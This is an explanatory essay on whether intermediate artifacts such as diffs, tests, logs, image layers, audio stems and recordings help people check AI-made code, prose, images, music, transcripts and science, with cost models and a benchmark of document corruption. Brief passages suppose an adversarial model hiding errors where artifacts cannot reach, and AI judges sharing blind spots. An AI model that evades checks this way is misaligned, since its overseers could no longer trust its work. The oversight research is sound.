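# Does overseeing AI work depend on having intermediate artifacts to inspect?

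## What a person can inspect in code, prose, images, sound and science

AI systems write software, draft reports, make pictures and songs, transcribe speech and propose scientific findings. In practice, much of the oversight of this work consists of deciding whether to accept the result. How hard that decision is may depend on what the checker can inspect. An intermediate artifact is something other than the finished product that a checker can open and examine, such as source code, a plan, a log or a musical score. Programmers use many of these every day, but the reader of an AI-written essay or the buyer of an AI-made picture often has none. That difference might explain why people can check AI work better in some fields than in others, though several other things might also explain it.

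Suppose a public library's software charges a late fee for books returned on the day they are due. A librarian asks an AI coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, to fix this. The agent sends back a pull request, a proposed change to the code that someone reviews before it is added. The reviewer then follows *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*, a user guide from the code-hosting site GitHub.

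The reviewer opens a tab called "Files changed" and sees a diff, which shows exactly what changed between two versions of a file. Two lines differ. One changes `returned >= due` to `returned > due`, which is the fix. The other lowers the daily fee from 25 cents to 20, which nobody asked for. The reviewer then opens the proposal in an online workspace and runs the tests, which are small programs that each run the work on a chosen input and report whether the result is as expected. One test returns a book on its due date, expects a fee of zero, and passes. The reviewer comments on the fee line, enters the old figure in a suggestion box, and approves the request once the agent has put the figure back. A week later the change turns out to upset the monthly accounts, so the reviewer reverts it, which returns the program to its previous state.

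Here the artifacts let a person locate a change, run the work, alter one part alone, and go back. All four abilities have limits, even in code. Editing a line can have effects in a file nobody edited. A passing test covers only the inputs someone thought of. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, because the user must now check them too. Reverting restores the program but doesn't compensate the people who paid the wrong fee in the meantime.

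### The same four questions in other fields

The table asks about each product as it commonly arrives, before anyone applies special tools to it.

| Product | Locate a change | Run it | Alter one part alone | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Diff, line by line | Yes, with tests | Yes in the text; effects can spread | Yes, even one change out of many |
| AI-written report | Diff, if an earlier draft exists | No | Yes for a sentence; the argument around it may stop fitting | Yes, to an earlier draft |
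| Generated image | Pixel comparison, often with differences everywhere | No | Seldom, without layers | Only to a whole earlier picture |
| Generated song | By ear, or by comparing waveforms | Playback, with no expected result to test against | Seldom, without separate tracks | Only to a whole earlier version |
| Speech transcript | Diff between two transcripts | Replay of the speech, if a recording exists | Yes, word by word | Yes, to an earlier text |
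| Laboratory claim | Comparison of drafts, data or lab notes, where these exist | Reanalysis of the data, or a repeat of the experiment | Yes, by repeating the experiment with one condition changed | Correction or retraction of the claim; used materials are gone |

It is tempting to read this as code on one side and everything else on the other, but that contrast fails in several places.

Prose is text, so a diff works on it as it does on code, but there is nothing to run. Prose could also come with far more intermediate material than it usually does. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) gives the example of an AI-written memo that recommends expanding telehealth, meaning medical care at a distance. To produce the memo, the system first makes digests of its sources, a table of claims, a list of criteria and a plan. Suppose a new condition is then added,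 that the scheme must not cost anything extra in its first year. If the list of criteria still exists, someone changes one entry and the system rebuilds the ranking of options, the plan and the memo, leaving the digests as they were. If only the memo survives, an editor has to guess which sentences depended on the old criteria. The paper is an argument with a proposed data model and reports no experiment, but it makes clear that a report often comes without intermediate artifacts because the system discarded them.

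An ordinary image file is a flat grid of pixels, with no separate parts to inspect. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen-Image-Layered*, attribute much of the difficulty of editing to this format, since everything in the picture shares one canvas. A computer can easily subtract one picture from another, but the result may not help a checker much, because many AI editors redraw the entire scene to change a lamp. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, found that a single editing call already disturbs the area outside the requested region and that repeated calls make it worse. Their controller uses a method from databases and version control. It commits an edit only if the edit passes separate checks, and otherwise rolls it back and logs the reason. Professional designers have long avoided the problem by working in layers.

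Music has had inspectable parts for centuries, such as scores and, more recently, studio recordings with a separate track for each instrument. AI song generators usually deliver only the finished mix, but that is changing. Suno, which makes one such generator, offers an editor that splits a song into stems (voice, drums, bass and so on) and transcribes audio into MIDI, a format that describes notes by pitch, timing and loudness. The company's announcement, *Introducing Studio 2.0* (Phipps, 2026), says users had requested MIDI more than any other addition. But notes don't specify the sound of the instrument, and the same melody can be played on a flute or a buzzing synthesizer. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynth*, therefore generate the synthesizer's settings along with the notes. For short sounds within the instrument's range, the notes and settings together form a description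 that a machine can play and a person can edit.

The useful artifact for checking a speech transcript is the recording, which exists before the AI does any work. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to play each clip, read transcripts from seven speech-recognition systems, and mark any words that corresponded to nothing in the sound. Some of the invented words appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct, where a reader without the audio would have little reason to suspect them.

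A clinician can't always check an AI-drafted note against a recording of the appointment. In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, Kuhn (2026) reviews ambient scribes, programs that listen to a medical appointment and draft the clinician's note. These programs turn sound into a transcript and the transcript into a note, so an early mistake carries forward. Some products store the audio, while others process it as it comes in. Kuhn warns that omissions may be harder to detect than plainly wrong insertions, and a clinician who has only the note must rely on memory to find them. Still, there are decent reasons to delete the records. According to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, some vendors delete verbatim records, and anyone who wants to keep them faces limits on data storage, the risk of security breaches, and legal exposure if a transcript disagrees with the signed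 note.

Scientific findings differ in how easily a person can check them. Szabo (2026), in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing*, separates direct replication, in which independent investigators repeat an experiment, from computational reproducibility, in which they reanalyse its raw data. If a finding was produced by computer, a checker who obtains the code and data can rerun the analysis. Checking a finding about living cells means repeating the experiment, and the original records are often missing. When Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments, the data needed to compute effect sizes were public for only four.

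### Where an artifact comes from

Two files can look alike on the screen and deserve very different amounts of confidence, depending on how they relate to the product.

A source artifact is one from which the product is generated, so changing it changes the product. *Editable Visual Design* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds posters and pages out of HTML and CSS, the languages of web pages. The headline is a line of text in a file, and editing that line changes the headline. A text prompt for an image generator barely meets the definition, because changing one word may redraw the whole image.

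A process record is a log or written trace made while the work was done. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) demonstrates one for an AI-assisted literature review, recording every exchange with the model along with the model's identity and settings. Editing the log would not change the review. A record can also leave things out or mislead, and Rosen and Rosen caution that a model's account of its own reasoning may be an after-the-fact story with little connection to how the model reached its answer.

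A reconstruction is an artifact that someone derives from the finished product afterwards. The layers that Zhang and colleagues recover from a flat picture are a good example, and their arithmetic shows what can go wrong. They treat a picture as a stack of layers, each with its colours and an opacity α between 0 and 1, and blend the stack from the bottom up:

Cᵢ = αᵢ · RGBᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) · Cᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the picture after i layers. Wherever the top layer is fully opaque, α equals 1, the second term is zero, and the picture contains no trace of the layers below. A model that reconstructs a lower layer has to make up the hidden part. Many different stacks blend to the same picture, so a person can't tell from the picture alone which of them, if any, its maker used.

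Most of the new tools for making flat AI products editable belong to this type. PetaPixel's *Canva’s New AI Tool Turns Flat Images Into Editable Layers* (2026) covers one in a consumer design program, *DrawAI* (2026) rebuilds flat images as editable drawings or slides, and Suno does something similar for sound by extracting stems from a mix. These reconstructions can be very useful for changing one part alone, but they are weak evidence of how the product was made. A reconstruction can also become the source of a new product. When Wu and colleagues convert a generated sound into a synthesizer program and play it, the new sound really does come from that program, even though the program is a guess about the original sound.

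### Judges, debate and consultancy

In AI safety research, scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not easily do or judge alone. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) considers systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The judge is the person, or the weaker model, that must decide whether the AI's work is correct. In debate, two AI speakers can contradict each other in front of the judge, while in consultancy a single AI argues its case and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary use of a chatbot has the structure of consultancy, since one model answers and one person decides whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate and consultancy with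 a simpler arrangement in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer.

Debate and consultancy give a judge arguments about the work, whereas an artifact is a piece of the work or a trace of it. A debater can use both, for example by pointing to line 40 of a program to support an argument.

### The question and its rivals

The question is whether giving a judge an intermediate artifact makes the verdict more accurate when the AI work, the judge and the time to decide stay the same. Wang and colleagues offer a suitable measure, V = E[A(s, y)], where s is a person's judgement of the work, y is the correct judgement, A is a score for how well the two agree and E is the average. This average can hide which kinds of error a judge makes. A judge who rejects everything, for example, never approves work that is wrong (a false positive) but is useless. An answer therefore needs to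 count rejections of good work as well as false positives. It also needs a separate measure of trust, because an artifact that made judges more confident but no more accurate would encourage overreliance, the acceptance of AI work that a reasonable check would have rejected.

If people do check AI code better than AI pictures or AI legal advice, and trust it more, intermediate artifacts are one possible explanation. The essay *Coding Agents Are Outliers* provides material for several others.

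- **More training data.** Code, tutorials, code reviews and accounts of past failures fill the public internet, while the daily work of a materials scientist leaves much less behind. A model with better training makes fewer mistakes in the first place, and a model that serves as judge may also be better at finding them.
- **Agreed right answers.** The essay holds that code either works or it doesn't, which is too strong, but the comparison stands: legal advice may prove itself only when a case ends years later, and people differ about good design. Where they differ, it is hard even to say what counts as a checking error.
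- **More expert checkers.** The people who build AI models are programmers, and so are most reviewers of code. The reader of an AI-written medical summary is often not a doctor. According to Wang and colleagues, experienced programmers like to inspect the details of the code, whereas novices rely more on explanations and on what they can see the program do.
- **Lower stakes.** A wrong line in a library's fee calculator costs an afternoon. If people accept code readily because its mistakes are cheap, that will look like trust in the checking. (Code also runs hospitals and power stations, so this can only be a claim about typical cases.)

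These explanations overlap with the artifacts. People had to agree that the fee on the due date is zero before the library's test could be written. Being able to revert a change is also part of what makes the stakes low. Wang and colleagues give the example of a smart-home agent that unlocks the front door by mistake, where reverting the action would not undo the damage.

Comparing fields is therefore weak evidence about whether oversight depends on intermediate artifacts. Code has rich artifacts, abundant training data, many agreed answers, expert reviewers and low-stakes mistakes. Mistakes in a generated song are also low-stakes, but songs have few of the other advantages. If judges do better on code than on songs, any advantage except the low stakes could explain it. Adding a few more fields helps little as long as the same advantages occur together.

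Varying the artifact within one field avoids this problem. For example, an experiment could randomly assign programmers to two groups and have both review the same twenty AI-written code changes, ten of them faulty. One group would see the running program and the agent's summary, and the other would also see the diff. The model, its training data, the right answers, the expertise and the stakes would be the same for both groups, so a difference in false positives larger than chance would produce must come from the diff. Where artifacts are scarce, the same design can add one instead of withholding it, by giving half the clinicians the recording along with the note, or half the readers the table of claims behind the memo.

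Such an experiment still has to account for time, since the second group has more to read and might do worse only because it hurried. Its result also may not hold for people unlike the participants. A diff that helps an expert may not help someone who cannot read code, and the benefit of diffs to programmers doesn't show how much layers would help a picture editor. Measuring how much of the gap between two fields comes from artifacts requires running the experiment in both.

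## Theory: when an artifact makes checking cheaper

An experiment that gives reviewers a diff or a recording is easier to interpret if we already have a theory of when the addition should help. Most of the relevant theory addresses slightly different problems, such as how to train models or why AI explanations so often disappoint, but it applies fairly well here.

### Easier to check than to do

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei collects tasks that take far less work to check than to do. A sudoku is one. A website like Instagram is another, since engineers needed years to build it and anyone can find out quickly whether it works. Wei cares about this because of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and a score for each answer shapes its later behaviour. That training needs a cheap way to score answers,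 so Wei expects AI to master the easily checked tasks. Five conditions make a task easy to check in this sense:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Checks on many solutions can run at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. The check can rank solutions from worse to better.

A clinician with one AI-drafted note to sign doesn't need the third and fifth conditions, and can accept a check that takes minutes. But the clinician does need an agreed standard for a correct note, and a check that reliably shows whether the note meets it. An artifact such as the recording can make the check quicker and more reliable, but it can't make people agree on the standard, for example when two editors differ about what makes an opening paragraph good.

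Wei also lists tasks that take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. The essay *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) puts translation in the same group, along with pulling one figure out of a table buried in a PDF, because checking the figure means finding the table again. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write misleading news articles and an AI agent with web search fact-check them. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing, though the ratio is probably lower for essays that aren't meant to deceive.

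Wei points out that preparation can reduce the work of checking. With an answer key, checking a competition problem means comparing two numbers. With a good set of test cases, nobody has to read a program to see whether it solves a coding exercise. Someone still has to write the key or the tests, but only once and in advance. In the PDF example, the checker no longer has to search if the model must return the page number and a cropped image of the table cell along with the figure. Sometimes preparation helps only in part. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up the checking of answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

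### Flaws that could be anywhere

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the broad claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. People often take this idea from computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Many of these problems seem very slow to solve, but this only shows that checking is easier among problems already known to be easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. A one-line program that prints "hello" is enough. Deciding whether somebody else's program halts is much harder, because no method can decide it for every program.

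Several readers replied that people don't check work this way. One compared the task to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is very close to six inches, the customer can ask for a taller one, just as a reviewer can send back a program that is too tangled to judge. Wentworth answered that this strategy looks much less promising against an adversary, because the checker has to be right about every input and a deceiver will look for a case that fools both the checker and the test. In Wentworth's view, peer review seems easy only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch everything.

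The same commenter granted that it is extremely hard to be sure software has no security holes, but said that a hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, which AI systems could do. The commenter had looked at results from a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, and thought the tricks were easy to recognise once explained. Another reader objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never establishes that none are left. Both seem right, because one example is enough to confirm that a line is wrong, but showing that nothing is wrong means covering every place where an error could be. Accepting a piece of work always involves claiming, in some form, that nothing is wrong.

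Another comment gives the clearest example of how an artifact helps. It is easy to make a semiprime by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the product has to factor it to be sure it is a semiprime. Factoring 8,051 takes some patience, and factoring a number hundreds of digits long can be impractical. If the maker also supplies the factors 83 and 97, the checker only has to multiply them and run two quick tests that they are prime. The factors are a source artifact, and they make the result easy to check when it would otherwise be harder to check than to produce. Other readers said that someone who claims a program halts can similarly supply a proof, and the checker can reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

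Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, about a disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, over whether people can safely hand alignment research to AI. In one example, a contractor sends back a big piece of code. Wentworth wants to know that it does the job and has no security holes, but describing the job precisely enough for a formal checking tool could take as much work as writing the code. A commenter explained that checking can be this hard because the checker must deal with whatever techniques the code uses, while the writer can stick to ones they understand. Others complained that Wentworth had treated "easier than doing the work" as if it meant "easy". One of them noted that most people couldn't make a pepper grinder but can tell whether theirs grinds pepper.

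The pepper grinder example is a reason not to expect too much from artifacts. Buyers can often see everything they care about in the finished product, as with a picture for a birthday card. Artifacts matter when a problem is hard to see in the finished product, such as a security hole or a false sentence that reads well. In those cases they can do more than save time. Another of Wentworth's examples is a biology paper about inflammation during skull surgery, which doesn't contain enough information for a reader to tell reliably whether its result is right. Spending another ten hours on the paper won't change that, but seeing the raw data might.

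### Explanations that settle the question

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) ask why explanations from AI systems have helped people so little. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only as far as it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. A person with only that answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in computer science, which is extra information that makes a solution quick to check, such as the factors of a semiprime.

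Most explanations in the reviewed studies describe what influenced the AI. Asked whether a film review is favourable, a model might highlight the phrases about stunning special effects that led it to say yes. Those highlights can be accurate and the answer still wrong if the critic goes on to call the film terrible. Highlighting works much better for checking an answer when the question is where Einstein was born and the model marks a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm.

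Fok and Weld tabulate 29 comparisons from published studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five, and in all of these the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were public, and the tasks differ in many ways besides the explanation. They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so no artifact can settle it at the time of the decision.

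Even in the maze, a path can only prove that there is a way out. If the path runs through a wall, there may still be another one that doesn't. Fok and Weld conjecture that if the AI claims to have found the nearest of three exits, a path to that exit would be little help, but the shortest paths to all three would be enough. The artifact therefore has to match the claim being checked. A diff of the lines an AI changed, for example, doesn't show whether it should have changed others too.

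*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations, and fewer still when the explanations were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones. They seem to decide whether to check partly by weighing effort against reward.

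### The price of a check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply cost reasoning to a whole economy. They write the cost of having a person verify a task as

cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the delay before the truth about the work comes out, and S is the checker's experience. Programmers see some mistakes within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Verification is affordable when it costs less than a budget B, which rises when the people who deploy the AI have to pay for its mistakes. If AI does a task cheaply and people can afford to verify it, the task falls in the "safe industrial zone". If AI does it cheaply and they can't, it falls in the "runaway risk zone". (Two more zones cover work that AI can't yet do cheaply.) Catalini and colleagues expect the risky zone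 to grow, because computing gets cheaper and human experience doesn't.

The test in the library example shortens t from a month, the time until the accounts fail to balance, to a second. An artifact also lowers the wages needed for checking. Experienced checkers work faster, but if their wages rise faster than their experience, the formula implies that hiring a better expert makes verification more expensive. A test result or a cropped table cell lets a lower-paid checker do part of the job.

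The paper offers a theory without estimates, and its formula doesn't account for checks that miss errors. This omission matters most when AI checks AI, which Catalini and colleagues themselves call an illusion of verification. Such a check is very cheap, but it may find almost no errors if the maker and the checker share blind spots.

A model of artifacts therefore needs a chance of detection. Let p be the chance that the work contains an error that matters, d the chance that a check finds the error if it is there, L the loss if nobody finds it, and c the cost of the check. Without a check the expected loss is p × L. With one it is c + p × (1 − d) × L. So the check pays when

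p × d × L > c

Suppose one in ten changes that an AI agent makes to a program contains an error that matters, and each missed error takes up 400 minutes of staff time. The numbers here are invented to show how the parts interact.

| What the reviewer uses | c (minutes) | d | p × d × L (minutes) | Net saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running program and the agent's summary | 15 | 0.3 | 12 | −3 |
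| A diff | 5 | 0.6 | 24 | 19 |
| Tests that already exist | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 19 |
| A diff and tests | 6 | 0.8 | 32 | 26 |

The last row assumes that reading the diff and running the tests miss errors independently. If the tests and the code reflect the same misunderstanding of the task, d falls back towards 0.6 and the tests add little.

In the first row the check isn't worth the effort, so a sensible reviewer skips it, and ten changes in a hundred go through with an error. With the diff and tests the reviewer does check, and only two go through with an error. Comparing the values of d alone would suggest that the artifact reduces the number from seven to two. An experiment that makes everybody check will therefore miss the part of an artifact's effect that comes from making the check worth doing in ordinary work.

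Tests also take time to write. Adding them to the diff saves seven minutes per change, so if they take an hour to write, they save time overall after nine changes. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) makes a related point about research papers. An author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to do the checking again, so a small improvement is worth more in a paper that many people rely on.

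A fuller version counts repairs and false alarms:

p × d × (L − R) > c + (1 − p) × f × F

Here R is the cost of repairing an error that the check finds, f is the chance that the check rejects good work, and F is the cost of such a rejection. A pixel comparison, for example, would have a high f for a picture the AI had redrawn from scratch.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the reviewer choose how long to look. If finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Checking is worth starting only if p is greater than κ / (L − R), which is about 0.85% when κ is 5 minutes, L is 600 and R is 10. When p is above that threshold, a worker who knows p lets errors through at a rate equal to the threshold, because a higher p only makes the worker look longer. Halving the AI's error rate therefore saves about three and a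 half minutes of checking per draft but does not change the rate of missed errors, as long as p stays above the threshold, whereas an artifact that halves κ also halves the rate of missed errors.

Lijo shows that this exact result holds for the formula for searching used here, but not for some others. The result also assumes that the worker knows p, which takes a lot of work to learn. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, someone would have to check 352 of its drafts and find no errors.

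### What each use of an artifact changes

Knowing where a change was made mainly lowers c. It also raises d for errors in the changed lines, but may lower d for errors elsewhere if reviewers stop looking there. Running the work raises d for errors that appear on the chosen inputs, and takes little effort once the test exists.

Being able to change one part without redoing the rest lowers R. It can also raise d, when a checker changes one assumption to see whether the conclusion changes as it should. Saving intermediate steps lowers R in a similar way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when an agent should pause for confirmation in order to minimize the expected time for the whole task. Suppose a task has ten five-minute steps and the agent makes a mistake in the second. Checking after step three leaves two steps to redo (10 minutes), whereas checking only at the end leaves nine (45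 minutes).

Being able to undo a change lowers L, which makes checking less worthwhile. A team that can revert any change in a minute may reasonably approve code after a glance, and an outsider could easily mistake this for confidence in the review.

Tests can also lower p, if the agent runs them and fixes the failures before handing over its work. But if the agent kept working until all the tests passed, a reviewer who reruns them will find little. The d of 0.5 in the table suits an agent that hasn't run the tests.

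A process record may lower c without raising d. Suppose the agent's log lists the files it opened while fixing the late fee. The reviewer then knows where to look, so trying out the program takes 8 minutes instead of 15, while d stays at 0.3. The check still saves 12 minutes, so it is now worth doing.

Reading the log can't replace the check, though, because much the same log could accompany a correct program or a faulty one. Suppose the log looks clean for 95% of good changes and 90% of faulty ones. The chance of an error, given a clean log, is

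(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

which is hardly better than the 10% the reviewer started with. Passing the tests in the table would bring it down to 5.3%, if good changes never fail them. A source artifact has the advantage that the product comes out of it. If the program charges the wrong fee, the mistake is somewhere in the code or in the data it uses, even if the reviewer overlooks it. A mistake may leave no trace in the log at all.

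This is why Fok and Weld rank verifiability above faithfulness for a single decision. Showing someone every weight in a large model would be faithful but practically useless. A justification that doesn't match how the model found its answer can still be enough if the reader can use it to verify the answer. For example, an honest account of how someone chose two primes doesn't prove anything about their product, but a reader who has the primes, 83 and 97, can check the product by multiplying them, even if they were chosen by luck.

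Records do raise d when the error lies in the process, for example when an agent used last year's data. A log that contains every command needed to regenerate the product also works as a source artifact. But a clean log may make reviewers behave as if p were much lower than it is. Lijo tested the effect of underestimating p by telling an AI reviewer, which checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings, that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The reviewer was one model working with explicit costs, so the result may not carry over to people.

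### Predictions

The rival explanations for code's advantage fit into the same inequality. Better training data lowers p, expert reviewers raise d and lower c, and low stakes mean a small L. Where people don't agree on the right answer, d has no clear meaning. Artifacts mostly affect c, d and R, so the model predicts several things that would be surprising if the rival explanations accounted for all of code's advantage.

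1. With the same work, reviewers and time, an artifact that determines or directly tests the product should reduce false positives. A process record should mostly make reviewers faster or more confident, except where the error is in the process.
2. The improvement should be limited to errors that the artifact can reveal. If a diff helped just as much with mistakes outside the changed lines, extra care or motivation would be a better explanation than the diff. By the same logic, a model that hides its errors where the artifact doesn't reach should remove most of the benefit.
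3. Artifacts should help little where the finished product is already quick to check, as with the easy mazes, or where nothing available could settle the answer.
4. The benefit should be larger when reviewers can choose whether to check than when an experimenter makes them.
5. As models improve, checking time should fall faster than the rate of missed errors, at least until people stop checking. Running existing tests should stay worthwhile for longer than reading diffs. With the table's other numbers and p at 1%, reading the diff costs 5 minutes to save 2.4, while running the tests costs 1 to save 2.
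6. People who can easily undo a change should check it less beforehand. This is a mistake only where the harm outlasts the undo.

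## Experiments that compare several domains directly

If people trust AI-written code more than AI-kept accounts, the reason may be that reviewers catch more of the errors in code, or that the code contains fewer errors. The first explanation concerns d in the inequality above, the chance that a check finds an error, and the second concerns p, the chance that the work contains one. A large Microsoft experiment measured p across an unusually wide range of work. The experiments with judges come closer to measuring d, but they cover far fewer fields.

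### Twenty edits to 52 kinds of document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) introduce the benchmark DELEGATE-52 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It covers 52 professional domains, including Python programming, accounting, crystallography, genealogy, recipes, fiction and music notation. For each domain, they collected about six real documents from the web, mostly a few pages long. For each document, they wrote five to ten editing jobs that someone might plausibly give an AI. They also gave the model related documents that the job didn't require, as an office search often would.

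Grading such edits usually requires an expert to write out the correct result of every job. Laban and colleagues avoid this by making each job reversible. One of their documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by category of expense. In a fresh session, where it can't see the original, it then merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A model that does both jobs perfectly returns the ledger it started with, so any difference in content means that something went wrong on the way out or on the way back. Ten of these round trips in a row make 20 edits, and the score after k edits is

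RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k edits, and sim is 1 if the two have the same content.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each domain to compute sim, because an ordinary diff would not distinguish a harmless change of wording from a corrupted number. The recipe program splits the text into ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

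They tested 19 models. By the end of the 20 edits, the three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98%. No other domain had a majority of models at that level, and the best model reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

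Laban and colleagues chose only domains whose standard file type is plain text, so a person can open and read every document and compare it line by line with an earlier version. A readable format therefore doesn't by itself make AI work reliable. Music notation was among the weaker domains, so having a model work on a score to make AI music easier to inspect might introduce new mistakes.

The models had no tools in the main experiment, so Python's advantage can't come from running the program during the work either. They received the files as text and wrote out new ones, as they did for recipes. Training is a more likely explanation. Models have read a great deal of Python, and developers can easily use tests to score a model's programs during training, as we would expect from Wei's argument about easily checked tasks. If so, code's artifacts helped months earlier, by producing a model that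 makes fewer mistakes. The structure of the text may also matter. Laban and colleagues found that models did better on repetitive, densely structured documents, such as chess records and descriptions of molecules, and worse on those with a large vocabulary that seldom repeats.

Giving the models tools didn't close the gap. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic set for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by six percentage points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models mostly rewrote files directly when they could have written a short program to make the change, although GPT 5.4 used code far more often than GPT 4.1 did. The benchmark also leaves out the jobs where tools help most, which are those a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Microsoft's later clarification, *Further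 Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, stresses that commercial systems add checking loops and specialised tools that can reduce these errors. It also puts the average loss in Python at under 1%.

The newest model in the experiment dates from March 2026. Scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so the 25% loss is a poor guide to how today's models perform. The differences between domains may last longer, since they appeared in both weak and strong models.

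### What those errors would look like to a checker

DELEGATE-52 shows what kind of errors human reviewers would have faced, but it can't show whether they would have caught them because it included no reviewers.

Most round trips did little or no damage and a few did a great deal, so the 25% loss over 20 edits was not a steady loss of about 1.4% per edit, which someone might tolerate in a rough draft. Drops of ten points or more in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had such a drop in the first round trip, and 38% had one by the end. A person who inspected the first couple of edits would usually find nothing wrong, and could easily decide that the model no longer needed watching. Early scores also predicted later scores poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had both kept about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20 they had kept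 48% and 64%.

The errors also change as models improve. Weak models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. Counting the transactions in a ledger before and after an edit catches a deletion but not an altered amount. Comparing the totals catches most altered amounts but not a wrong date. These checks are tests like the ones programmers write, and an accountant could set them up with very little effort, but ledgers usually lack them because nobody has written them.

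Diffs are of limited help with the tasks that models did worst on, such as splitting, merging and classifying items. When the Hack Club ledger is split into several files, a line-by-line diff shows the old file as entirely deleted and the new files as entirely added. The diff contains all the information, but the reader has to match up the entries one by one. Diffs work much better for a small change in one place, like the late fee in the library example, but models also handle these edits well.

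Users could use the round trip as a check. After a model splits a ledger, a user can ask a fresh session to merge it and compare the result with the original, which gives a short, readable diff. A clean result is good evidence that nothing went missing. It doesn't show that the split was right, because a model that ignored the instruction and returned the ledger untouched would also pass. (Laban and colleagues confirmed that their models attempted the edits.) The method also fails for tasks that can't be reversed, such as shortening a report.

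Asking another AI to compare the two versions could not replace a purpose-built comparison. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 and several generic measures rate how similar pairs of documents were. None of these ratings explained more than 25% of the variation in the scores from the domain-specific programs. Because those programs are the standard here, a flaw in one of them would make the AI look less accurate than it is. Still, a judge that looks at overall similarity can easily miss a single wrong digit, since it is such a small part of a document.

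### Spreadsheets and pictures

*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark that also compares formats, has AI agents edit office files and checks whether the content, formatting and structure survive. In the longest and most complex jobs, success on Excel spreadsheets fell almost to zero, while success on PDF files held up relatively well. Richer artifacts did not go with better work here, since a spreadsheet has formulas that a reviewer can open and recalculate, whereas a PDF is closer to a printed page. Those formulas also give the agent more ways to make mistakes, because they refer to other cells and moving one column can break calculations elsewhere in the file. A PDF has few such connections.

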